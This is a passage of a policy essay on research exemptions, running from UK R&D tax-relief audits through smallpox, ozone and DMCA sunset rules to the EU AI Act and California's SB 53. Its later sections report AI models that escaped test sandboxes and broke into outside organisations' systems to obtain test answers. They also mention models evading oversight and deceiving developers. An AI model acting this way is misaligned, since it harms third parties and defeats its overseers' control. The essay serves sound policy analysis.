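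Random selection avoids both mistakes because making a false claim look convincing does not keep it out of the sample. When HMRC samples some groups more heavily than others, it can correct for this by weighting the results. It also adds an allowance for errors that inspectors miss.

Checks of suspicious claims are just as unreliable for tracking a trend. Between 2022–23 and 2023–24, the share of these checks that led to a correction rose from 71% to 77%, while the estimated share of relief lost fell from 9.9% to 6.4%. The correction rate may have risen only because inspectors had become better at choosing which claims to check.

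Random audits are a poor deterrent by themselves. The first round covered 500 of roughly 85,000 claims, so a false claim had about a 0.6% chance of being picked. They are useful for showing whether the other checks work and where to aim them. A regulator needs both random and targeted audits, and should keep their results separate. The body that may audit American pathogen researchers' attestations at random could publish a similar estimate for those attestations.

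Small samples are also weak evidence that abuse is rare. If 3% of claims are false, a random sample of 100 has about a 1 in 20 chance of containing no false claims.

### How much credit the reforms deserve

HMRC made four main changes to its checks:

- Detailed project information: since August 2023, every claim has needed a form describing the research. About half of claimants had previously sent no supporting information.
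- A named responsible person: since the same month, a company has had to name an officer responsible for the claim and any adviser who helped prepare it.
- Advance notice: for accounting periods from April 2023, companies that are new to the relief, or returning after a long gap, must tell HMRC within six months of the period's end that they intend to claim.
- More staff: the number of people checking research claims rose from about 100 in 2020–21 to more than 500 in 2024.

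The third round of random audits is the best test of these changes. HMRC sampled 350 claims filed between November 2023 and February 2024, after the form became compulsory. The estimated error rate in the smaller companies' scheme was 11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.4% to 15.5%. Even the upper bound is far below the 25.8% for 2021–22.

The government also made the smaller companies' scheme less generous in April 2023, which should have discouraged false claims, but this cannot directly explain the improvement in this sample. The audited claims were for accounting periods that ended in 2022–23, and HMRC notes in its official statistics that claims for that year used the old rates. Advance notice cannot directly explain the improvement either, because it applied only to later periods.

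That leaves the form, the named officer, the extra staff and the publicity about wrong claims. HMRC told its auditors that the form had helped. This is plausible because a restaurant owner who has to describe a scientific uncertainty may realise that there isn't one. But HMRC introduced the form for everyone at once while also expanding its checks, so nobody can measure the effect of each change separately. If it had first required the form from a random half of claimants, it could have compared the two groups.

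The fall in the number of claims is evidence that the crackdown deterred doubtful ones. Claims under the smaller companies' scheme fell by 23%, from 71,905 for 2021–22 to 55,325 for 2022–23. The value of claims fell most in arts and entertainment and in hospitality, sectors where HMRC expects little research.

The fall in the overall error rate overstates the improvement, however, because the smaller companies' scheme, where most errors occur, shrank from about 62% of the relief in 2021–22 to 41% in 2023–24. If the error rate within each scheme had stayed the same, this shift would have cut the overall rate from 17.6% to about 13.2%, roughly two-fifths of the actual fall to 6.4%. The crackdown may have caused part of the shift by discouraging small claims, but the lower payments and the growth of the other scheme probably contributed too.

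Changes in method make the yearly figures harder to compare. ABGI UK, a firm that advises on research claims, notes in *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025* (2025) that HMRC moved to an accruals basis for the 2022–23 estimate, which changed how it assigned relief to years. The later fall in the figure for the smaller companies' scheme, from 14.7% to 11.1%, is not statistically significant.

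HMRC obtained the projected 5.3% by applying the 2023–24 audit results to newer spending, so the figure is not evidence of further progress. HMRC will probably not publish audit-based figures for 2025–26 until its 2028–29 accounts. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, still considers the losses large enough to qualify its opinion on HMRC's accounts.

### Genuine claims that fail

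The crackdown also hurt some companies that had done real research. The Chartered Institute of Taxation (CIOT), a professional body for tax advisers, accepted that HMRC had to act against false claims. But in a letter to HMRC, *R&D tax relief enquiries* (2023), it complained that mass checks were harming genuine claimants, and that inspectors took aggressive positions and refused to talk to companies. The new form caused trouble too. According to CIOT's *R&D compliance activity and new compliance measures* (2023), HMRC reported a failure rate of 45% at first and about 15% by November 2023, but a company that files the form incorrectly may still have done the research.

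HMRC's own figures partly support the complaints. In 2023–24, HMRC ruled on 475 complaints about its handling of research claims and upheld 207. Checks took 246 days on average, and 23% ended with no correction, which suggests that about 2,200 companies with sound claims went through a check.

Formal challenges rarely succeeded. HMRC completed 251 internal reviews of disputed decisions that year, confirmed 214 and cancelled fewer than five. Only one case reached a tribunal hearing, and HMRC won. This is weak evidence that the refusals were right, because the reviewers work for HMRC and many companies cannot afford a dispute. In 2021–22 the relief on the smallest claims averaged roughly £1,000, less than a professional adviser might charge to defend a claim.

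Donna Challinor, who works for an accountancy firm, argues that the falling error rate is open to interpretation because companies have withdrawn valid claims (Challinor (2025), in *HMRC Annual Report 2024-25*). Her objection is sound, because the error rate doesn't measure how many genuine claimants have left. Suppose 25 of 100 claims are false, and tougher checks drive away 20 of the false ones. The error rate falls from 25% to 6%. If 20 genuine claimants leave as well, it still falls to 8%, and the policy looks almost as successful. If a genuine company gives up during a random audit, HMRC may count its claim as an error, which would overstate the error rate.

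Wrongful refusals can be measured the same way as false claims. An outside panel of scientists could re-examine a random sample of the claims that inspectors refused or companies withdrew. Finding genuine researchers who never claimed would be harder, and would require surveying companies that do research.

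## Setting an end date: smallpox virus, ozone-depleting chemicals and copyright

Audits can show how many claims under an exemption are false, but not whether anyone still needs the exemption. A sunset clause makes lawmakers decide that by a set date. Governments have set end dates on permission to keep the last stocks of smallpox virus, to use ozone-depleting chemicals in laboratories, and to break digital locks on copyrighted works, with very different results.

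### How an end date should work

Under a permanent exemption, critics have to gather evidence and persuade lawmakers to change it, and the exemption continues if nobody acts. Under a sunset clause, the users have to show that they still need the exemption, and it ends if they fail or don't try. This puts the burden on the people who know most about the work. Japan never faced such a test over JARPA II, its whaling programme with no end date.

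An end date can also make relabelling unprofitable. In the earlier example, a false research label cost a company $3.5 million, including the expected penalty. If the exemption saves the company $2 million a year, the company loses $1.5 million over a one-year term but gains $2.5 million over a three-year term. A company that expects automatic renewal will also count the savings from later terms, so a short term deters it only if renewal is uncertain.

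Uncertainty also has a cost for honest users. A team may not start a five-year study under an exemption that has one year left.

### The last stocks of smallpox virus

Smallpox killed between a quarter and a third of the people it infected. In 1980 the World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated. Two laboratories still hold the virus: the CDC in Atlanta and Vector, a Russian state research centre in Siberia.

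In 1996, the Assembly first set a date for destroying these stocks. It has since postponed destruction repeatedly to allow more research, as Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?* recounts.

| Year | Assembly's position | Date for destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks, after a further decision | 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | Keep them temporarily for research | End of 2002 at the latest |
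| 2002 | Keep them until research has advanced further | None |
| 2011 | Destroy them eventually; discuss a date in 2014 | None |
| 2016 | Review research needs and return to the issue in 2019 | None |
| 2024 | Keep them for research; review in 2029 or sooner | None |

The important change came in 2002, when the deadline began to depend on the progress of the research it was supposed to limit. The resolution, reproduced in the World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002), still called keeping the virus "temporary" and required research to be time-limited and periodically reviewed. But members would propose a new date only once the research had achieved enough, and scientists can nearly always find another useful question to study.

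#### The committee that reviews the research

WHO set up an expert committee in 1999 to oversee the work. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, its members come from every WHO region. It oversees all research with the live virus, safety inspections and the distribution of viral DNA to other researchers. Each project needs approval through the committee, which reports to the Assembly every year.

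In 2007 the Assembly added requirements that the research benefit public health and that WHO's members have access to any resulting drugs and vaccines, according to the *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024). WHO also inspects both laboratories every two years.

These are real controls on individual projects, and the committee does ask whether scientists could manage without the live virus. By 2019 it had concluded that developing safer vaccines no longer required it, except in studies already approved. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists that wants the stocks destroyed, has cited this finding. But the stocks are no closer to being destroyed if another kind of research still requires the virus.

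The activists also complained that the programme was growing when it should have been shrinking. The People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* argued that a major review in 2011 had found the research nearly finished, yet the committee's report that year showed the scope and number of projects increasing. The number of projects is an imperfect measure, since a programme may need several small studies to finish a drug, but the increase should have prompted the Assembly to ask for an explanation.

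#### Keep or destroy

The original argument for keeping the smallpox virus was that terrorists might release it. Most people born since routine vaccination ended have no immunity. Ferber reported in *Smallpox debate flares again* that Cathy Laughlin, a senior American government virologist, believed it would be harder to develop an antiviral drug and a safer vaccine without controlled research on the live virus.

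The research has since produced two antiviral drugs for smallpox and a safer vaccine, all approved by American regulators. Health workers have also used the vaccine against mpox, a related disease. Supporters can cite these products as proof that the programme works, but opponents can reply that it has delivered what its supporters said they needed.

Opponents also fear an accident or theft. The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, worked at a medical school in Birmingham, England, that had a smallpox laboratory. At the 2011 Assembly, a Malaysian diplomat said there was no longer any scientific justification for keeping the virus, according to the newspaper Dawn. About 20 countries, including Iran, Thailand and Zimbabwe, opposed a further delay, and supporters of the delay included the European Union, Canada and China.

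WHO reported in 2019 that synthetic biology now allowed scientists to recreate the virus, so destroying the two official stocks would not permanently remove the danger. It would also leave any forgotten or hidden samples, like the vials that FDA researchers found in 2014. But if scientists could recreate the virus in an emergency, there is also less reason to keep the stocks.

The purpose of keeping the smallpox virus has also widened. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping it for work on mpox as well as smallpox. That may be justified, but scientists can study the mpox virus directly, so the committee should explain what the smallpox virus adds.

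#### Why the date kept moving

The 1996 date was weak from the start because destruction required another decision, and if members disagreed, the virus stayed where it was. The Assembly's resolutions also do not legally bind the United States and Russia, which hold the stocks. An end date that depends on the users' consent is close to a self-judging exemption. Tanne's *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus* reports that in 2005 both countries argued for keeping the virus and extending the research.

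Members also had a good reason to hesitate, because if destroying the virus proved a mistake, they could reverse it only by recreating the virus. They could have set a milder default, under which all experiments stopped on the end date but the virus stayed locked away. Scientists would then have had to justify restarting their work, and a deadlock would not have led to the virus being lost for good.

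As of December 2026, both laboratories still hold the virus. WHO inspected the Atlanta laboratory from 27 April to 1 May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction. Laboratory safety lowers the risk of keeping the virus but is not evidence that anyone still needs it.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals in laboratories

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Its members can exempt a use as essential if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for society, and has no feasible substitute. Normally a government must nominate each use. In 1994, members created a single worldwide exemption, with a time limit, for laboratories, which use small amounts in many procedures.

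#### Purity, containers and reports

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* sets out the conditions. The secretariat is the UN office that serves the treaty.

- Purity: most of the chemicals must be at least 99.5% pure, and a few at least 99%.
- Containers: suppliers may sell them only in resealable containers or cylinders smaller than three litres, or in glass ampoules of up to 10 millilitres.
- Labels: each container must carry a warning that the contents deplete the ozone layer and are for laboratory use only. It must also tell users to collect and recycle any surplus if practical.
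- Reports: each year governments must report the purity and quantity of each chemical produced, the procedure that requires it, and the progress made towards eliminating that use.

The first two conditions make the exemption nearly useless to anyone outside a laboratory. Carbon tetrachloride, once a common cleaning solvent, weighs about 1.6 kilograms a litre, so a three-litre bottle holds less than 5 kilograms. Someone who wanted a tonne for industrial cleaning would have to buy more than 200 bottles of a costly high-purity product. These conditions lower B, the gain from a false label in the relabelling inequality, and an inspector can check them without judging any science.

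#### Striking off uses

A 1998 decision, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/19*, extended the exemption to the end of 2005. Each year, a panel of technical experts would report on procedures that no longer needed the chemicals, and members would then decide which uses to remove from the exemption. A government could still nominate a removed use for an individual exemption, so a laboratory with an unusual need might still be allowed to use the chemicals.

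The UNEP Ozone Secretariat (2019) lists the uses that members have removed from the exemption. The first were activities that merely happened in laboratories, such as running refrigerators, cleaning electronic parts and sterilising materials. In 1999 members removed forensic fingerprinting and tests for oil in water and tar in road materials. They later removed a test on coal and most uses of methyl bromide.

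Finding a substitute did not always end an exemption. By 2009 the experts had identified alternatives for many more procedures, including measuring the stiffness of leather and removing grease from glassware. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXI/6*, members left these exemptions in place and pressed the organisations that write testing standards to approve other methods. Some official standards still required the old chemicals, and a laboratory that must follow such a standard cannot switch by itself.

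After testing water for oil with carbon tetrachloride lost its general exemption, developing countries could continue the practice until the end of 2014 if they thought it justified. China then needed individual authorisation. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIX/5* allowed it 65 tonnes for 2018 and recorded its promise to stop from 2019. The process took almost twenty years from the loss of the general exemption, but China eventually had to request a specific amount and commit to an end date.

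#### Removing the end date

Members never let the whole exemption lapse. They extended it to 2007 in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/8*, to 2011 in *Decision XIX/18*, to 2014 in *Decision XXI/6*, and to 2021 in *Decision XXVI/5*. In 2018 they also added a group of chemicals called HCFCs, which laboratories would still need after 2020 (*Decision XXX/8*).

In 2019 members extended the exemption indefinitely. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/5* gives their reasons: laboratories worldwide had used less than 160 tonnes in four years, and removing uses one at a time took more administrative effort than the environmental benefit justified. Members can still review the exemption, but it now continues if they do nothing.

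American figures support that decision. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's rule *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2021), exempt consumption in the United States peaked at 55 tonnes in 2004 and fell to 4.2 tonnes in 2019, a drop of 92%. These tonnes are weighted by how much each chemical harms the ozone layer. About 1,000 laboratories still relied on the exemption. When the agency proposed to drop the American end date, it received two comments, both in favour.

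It is unclear how much the reviews contributed to the fall in consumption. The United States had adopted the 1999 removals by 2002, two years before consumption peaked, so the removals cannot be the main cause. The agency observed that many users had switched even though they could still use the exemption. The purity and container rules, which remain in force, probably did more than the end date to prevent abuse.

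Members have kept a lighter review, in which the experts now cover laboratory uses in a report every four years, next due in 2026, and must report sooner if important new information appears. In May 2026 the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026) said that its chemicals committee had found no such information. This review seems sufficient for a few tonnes of chemicals in small bottles, but it would be a poor model for an exemption whose use was growing.

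### Breaking digital locks

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, bans breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD or the lock on a car's software. The ban can apply even when copying or studying the work would otherwise be lawful. Congress therefore let the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office.

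Each exemption lasts three years. One lets good-faith security researchers bypass a lock to look for flaws in a device's software. They must use what they learn mainly to make such devices, or the people who use them, safer, and they must not help others infringe copyright. The exemption therefore combines a purpose test with an output rule.

#### Who has to prove what

People who want a new exemption must prove that the ban is more likely than not to harm lawful uses of a particular class of works over the next three years (Federal Register, 2024). The Register of Copyrights also considers the effect on research and teaching and on the market for the works. The initial petition can be short, but the U.S. Copyright Office expects a full legal and factual case in the first round of comments.

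For many years users had to make their case from scratch every time. This kept the deadline meaningful, but it sometimes hurt people with a good case. In 2012 the Librarian declined to renew an exemption that let owners unlock newly bought mobile phones to switch networks. More than 100,000 people signed a petition in protest, and in 2014 Congress restored the exemption.

Since the 2018 round, the Copyright Office has used a simpler procedure for renewals. Users file a short form stating that they still need the exemption and why. If nobody raises meaningful opposition (evidence or argument that the need has ended), the Register recommends renewal. If someone does, the exemption goes through the full process. Users cannot use the short form to widen an exemption. Even a change in its wording requires a new petition, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

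In the 2024 round, the Copyright Office received 38 renewal petitions, and the Register recommended renewing every exemption that someone had petitioned to renew. Nobody petitioned for the one that let people with physical disabilities play video games with alternative controllers, so it lapsed. Users may no longer have needed it, or they may have had no organisation to file the petition. A regulator could find out which by contacting known users before the deadline.

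#### The refusal for AI research

In the same round, researchers asked for an exemption to test the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, for instance by looking for bias. The Librarian refused, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

The Copyright Office's reasoning was more favourable to the researchers than its decision. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the office concluded that several common techniques do not by themselves break this law. These include writing prompts that get past a model's safeguards and creating new accounts to reach a system. Alger (2024), in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, reported that the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, had repeatedly asked for this clarification.

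The petitioners lost partly because they had not shown that this ban stopped them. That burden of proof is sensible, since an exemption from a rule that does not apply would achieve nothing. But the office's reading does not bind the courts, and a researcher who does have to break a digital lock still has no exemption for this work. The reading also does not resolve other legal risks for outside AI safety researchers, such as a company's terms of use.

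#### The next round

The tenth round began in June 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports 43 renewal petitions. On 28 October the office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions from October 2027 to October 2030.

Opponents raised meaningful objections to the exception for repairing medical devices, so its supporters will have to prove their case again. It is one of the ten classes of proposals in the full process. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027, and replies on 22 March.

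### When a review can end an exemption

All three regimes required periodic review, but they differed in what happened if no one made a decision and in how much users had to prove.

| | Smallpox virus | Laboratory chemicals before 2019 | Digital locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody decides | Stocks remain | Exemption ends | Exemption ends |
| Who must make the case | In practice, those who want destruction | Governments report needs; experts look for substitutes | Users, with a lighter burden for unopposed renewals |
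| Who checks substitutes | Expert committee | Expert panel | Mostly the parties, in contested cases |
| Effect of review | Destruction postponed | Some uses removed | Some exemptions lapsed |

The most important design choice is whether an exemption ends or continues when nobody acts. Experts have reviewed smallpox research for more than 25 years, probably with more care than most copyright renewals get, but their findings could not end it without agreement among governments. The video-game exemption ended because nobody filed a form to renew it. That was not necessarily a good decision, but it shows that the deadline was binding.

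An automatic end does not guarantee a serious review, though. The members of the Montreal Protocol renewed the laboratory exemption every time, and most copyright exemptions now pass with little scrutiny. The ozone reviews had substance because experts examined individual uses. Members could remove fingerprinting from the exemption without deciding whether chemists in general still needed the chemicals. If their only choice had been to keep or end the whole exemption, they would probably have kept it.

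The copyright procedure requires a full case for renewal only when someone disputes the need for an exemption, so honest users don't have to make one every three years. The procedure depends on opponents who have a reason to object. Film studios and device makers watch these exemptions because they have money at stake, but the people a dangerous experiment might harm may not know it exists. A safety regulator that copied the short renewal form would need to appoint someone to argue against renewal, or fully review a random sample of unopposed renewals.

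## What current AI rules exempt as research

The copyright exemption that AI researchers sought in 2024 would have lasted three years, and they had to show they needed it. The research exemptions in the EU AI Act have no end date, and a company can rely on them without applying. A dispute over them arose in 2026, after AI models that companies were testing got into other organisations' computer systems. California and New York regulate the largest developers directly and make narrower exceptions for research.

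### Two exemptions in the EU AI Act

Both exemptions are in Article 2. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before a company places them on the market or puts them into service, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows that the July 2026 amendments changed other parts of the article but not these two paragraphs.

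Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI that scientists build as a research instrument, such as a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. The exemption lasts as long as the model is used only for science. Article 2(8) exempts the work of developing an AI product until the product is released. A company training its next chatbot has to rely on Article 2(8) because it plans to sell the result.

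The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the rules. For certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the company must submit a test plan to an authority for approval and normally needs the informed consent of the people involved, conditions that resemble those for drug trials. It can still be hard to tell real-world testing from development. When a hospital runs a diagnostic program on live patient records, checking only whether the software works looks like development, but measuring how well it diagnoses those patients is probably real-world testing.

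The word "sole" makes Article 2(6) stricter than the whaling convention, because a system with a second purpose loses the exemption. Under the preamble to the EU AI Act, any other AI system remains subject to the Act even if scientists use it for research, as when a laboratory asks an ordinary chatbot about chemistry.

The research exemptions are weak because firms don't have to file a claim to use them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how firms might reduce their duties under the Act through "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It groups the strategies by whether they concern the Act's scope, exemptions from some of its provisions, or the category a firm's activities fall into. The two research exemptions concern scope, where firms stand to gain the most, because a firm outside the Act's scope has no duties under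 it.

Honest users also find the wording difficult. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, stakeholders have asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, how the exemptions work in practice, especially in pre-clinical research and product development.

### Science and product development

The Act does not define scientific research. Its preamble only contrasts it with product-oriented research, which comes under the Act once the product is in use. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Matteo Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looks to the REACH chemicals regulation for the difference, since it draws a similar line. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can include pilot plants and full-scale production. Pistillo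 takes two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose.

Models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the failure safely would count as science on both tests. So would models built to make the inner workings of neural networks easier to understand. Methods for using computer chips more efficiently or fixing weaknesses in existing systems would count as product development.

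Neither scale nor purpose is a reliable test by itself. CERN's particle collider is enormous and plainly scientific, and EU data-protection law describes scientific research broadly, including privately funded work, without mentioning scale. Purpose is hard to judge because a company may discover a new learning method in a basic research project and later use it to train all its products. At a company that sells AI, almost any finding about AI could eventually improve a product. If that possibility were enough to lose the exemption, the company could hardly ever use it for AI research, but if it were irrelevant, the company could call most of its work science. The judges in the whaling case handled a similar problem by comparing the programme with its written objectives, but a company relying on Article 2(6) doesn't have to write down its objectives.

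Pistillo also leaves open what happens when scientists build a research-only system around a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task). The system may have a single scientific purpose even though the model inside it does not. Because Article 2(6) refers to systems or models, the system might be exempt while the model remains covered by the Act.

### Use inside the company

A company's most capable model is often not yet public. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Before a release, employees can use a model to write code, review security or help train its successor, and the company could describe all of this as testing.

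The Act never states whether internal deployment counts. Pistillo finds four phrases in Article 2(1) that could cover it, though each has a weakness.

| Wording | How it could cover internal use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Putting into service" | The definition includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU | It applies to AI systems, and Article 2(1) does not use it for general-purpose models |
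| "Placing on the market" | The definition covers supply for use in a commercial activity, even free of charge | Few people would say that a company's private tool is on the market |
| "Deployers" in the EU | Staff in a European office use the system for their work | A company could keep the system out of its European offices |
| Output "used in the Union" | A system abroad produces results that European staff use | A regulator would have to trace the results |

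The research exemption is most problematic for general-purpose models. The Act applies to the maker of an AI system once it places the system on the market or puts it into service. For a general-purpose model, the Act applies only once the maker places the model on the market, and its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. Read literally, this would let a company run its most powerful model internally for years without any of the duties of a model provider.

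Pistillo answers that a model on its own is of little use. To automate research, a company has to connect it to tools, data and computing power, which makes it part of a system. According to the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once the company that made it builds it into one of its own systems and puts that system into service. Pistillo adds that it would be odd for the Act to cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its strongest ones.

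The same recital partly weakens this answer. It exempts a company from the duties for models when the company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A tool for booking meeting rooms would qualify, but a model that writes the code for the company's next product probably would not, because the product depends on it. Pistillo's reading therefore seems right for the internal uses that matter most. However, it relies heavily on a preamble, which courts use to interpret a law but not to override it.

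Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external, so the exemption would end when staff start using the system in their jobs. That line is reasonable but hard to see from outside, because engineers who try a new model on real work are testing and using it at the same time. Unlike a release, the change from testing to internal use may leave no public record, so relabelling or drift would be easiest at that point.

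### Duties that start with training

The Act places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means the largest ones. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), as quoted by PPC Land, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", the long first stage of training. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* confirms that these duties apply from then through all later development.

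This seems to contradict Article 2(8), which exempts development before release. Some legal writers reconcile the two by saying that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, but that enforcement begins only at release. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch mention this view in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

Suppose a company starts training a model in January, runs a dangerous test in June and releases the model in Europe in October. On this reading, the company had to manage the model's risks in June, and from October the Commission can act if it didn't. If the company cancels the release, the June test may fall outside the Act entirely. Whether the Act covers a test can therefore depend on a business decision made months later, and a regulator may not know at the time of an accident whether it has any authority.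 A company with a dangerous model also has less to fear from the Act if it only uses the model internally.

### Tests that reached outside systems

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. The company had turned off some safeguards for the test and confined the models to an isolated environment. The models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers, apparently without any human telling them to.

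Other companies had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. In September, Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had treated what it found online as part of the exercise.

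More OpenAI cases emerged. In May, its agents had left a test and interfered with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. An Australian government health portal was breached in June, and another incident had affected a German website by early September.

A company that loses control of a genuine test may have been careless and may owe its victims compensation, but it hasn't relabelled other work as research. According to public accounts, these companies were running the tests they said they were running, and the Act itself requires makers of the largest models to test them for dangerous abilities. Under the starch ruling, abuse would require that someone staged a test to gain the exemption, and nothing published suggests that anyone did.

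The accidents expose a gap in the exemption. Lawmakers can reasonably exempt tests partly because a contained test puts few people at risk, but that reason no longer applies once a model reaches someone else's computers. The exception for real-world testing doesn't clearly cover these accidents, because real-world testing is defined as a test that a company runs outside the laboratory to collect data, and these companies had meant to keep their tests inside the laboratory or within an agreed scope.

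### The incident that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but did not report the RubyGems incident. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that the Act had required a report. Bastians and Herbosch, writing in October, thought legal uncertainty might partly explain the omission.

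The Act's definition of a serious incident covers four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breach of duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Lawmakers wrote this list for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules on models. Of its four items, only harm to property plausibly fits the attack on Hugging Face, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines therefore add serious cybersecurity breaches. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so a company that ignores its interpretation takes a risk.

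A report is also due only if the Act covers a model involved in the incident. OpenAI said the unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was not intended for the public. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way and before the attackers got into Hugging Face's systems. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that a useful report had to describe the unreleased model as well.

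If the unreleased model had carried out the attack alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report it. Regulators would then be least likely to hear about unreleased models, which are the ones they know least about.

### The EU inquiry

By early September 2026 the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. It said it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

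OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests asking how they contain and test their models, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

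Some lawyers argue that the research exemption exempts these tests from the Act. But people familiar with the inquiry think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), an account of a Bloomberg report.

The Commission's better argument is the one about risk assessment. If testing a model counted as placing it on the market, Article 2(8) would exempt almost nothing, since it covers testing before market placement. The duty to assess risk avoids this problem because it applies to the provider of a marketed model throughout the model's life, including before release. This argument would fit GPT-5.6 Sol well. It would also fit any model that was already on sale in the EU when its maker tested it, because Article 2(8) covers only work before that point.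 It is much weaker for a model its maker never intends to release.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. That is a good argument about what the law should achieve, but weaker evidence of what its present wording means. Lagodinsky thought the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad.

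Timing could also complicate the case. The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the incidents at RubyGems and Hugging Face. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, which is at most €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion.

Experts disagree about what else the Commission can do. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the Commission could not take a model off the European market, but Soares reports that it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power is of limited use against a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another.

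As of early December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic, but Stanciuc reported on 6 December that it was preparing proceedings against both, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

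### California's rules on internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, has no general exemption for research. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 explicitly covers a developer's internal use of its own models, a point on which readers of the EU Act disagree. A large developer must publish how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. A company can't avoid these duties by keeping a model to itself or calling its use a test.

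The exemptions for research are mainly in two definitions. Giving a model to outsiders doesn't count as "deployment" if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so a company can send a model to outside testers before publishing the transparency report due at release. A developer also doesn't have to report that a model deceived it to escape control if this happened in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. Both exceptions are sensible. Without the second, developers might have to make an emergency report to the state every time such an evaluation provoked deception.

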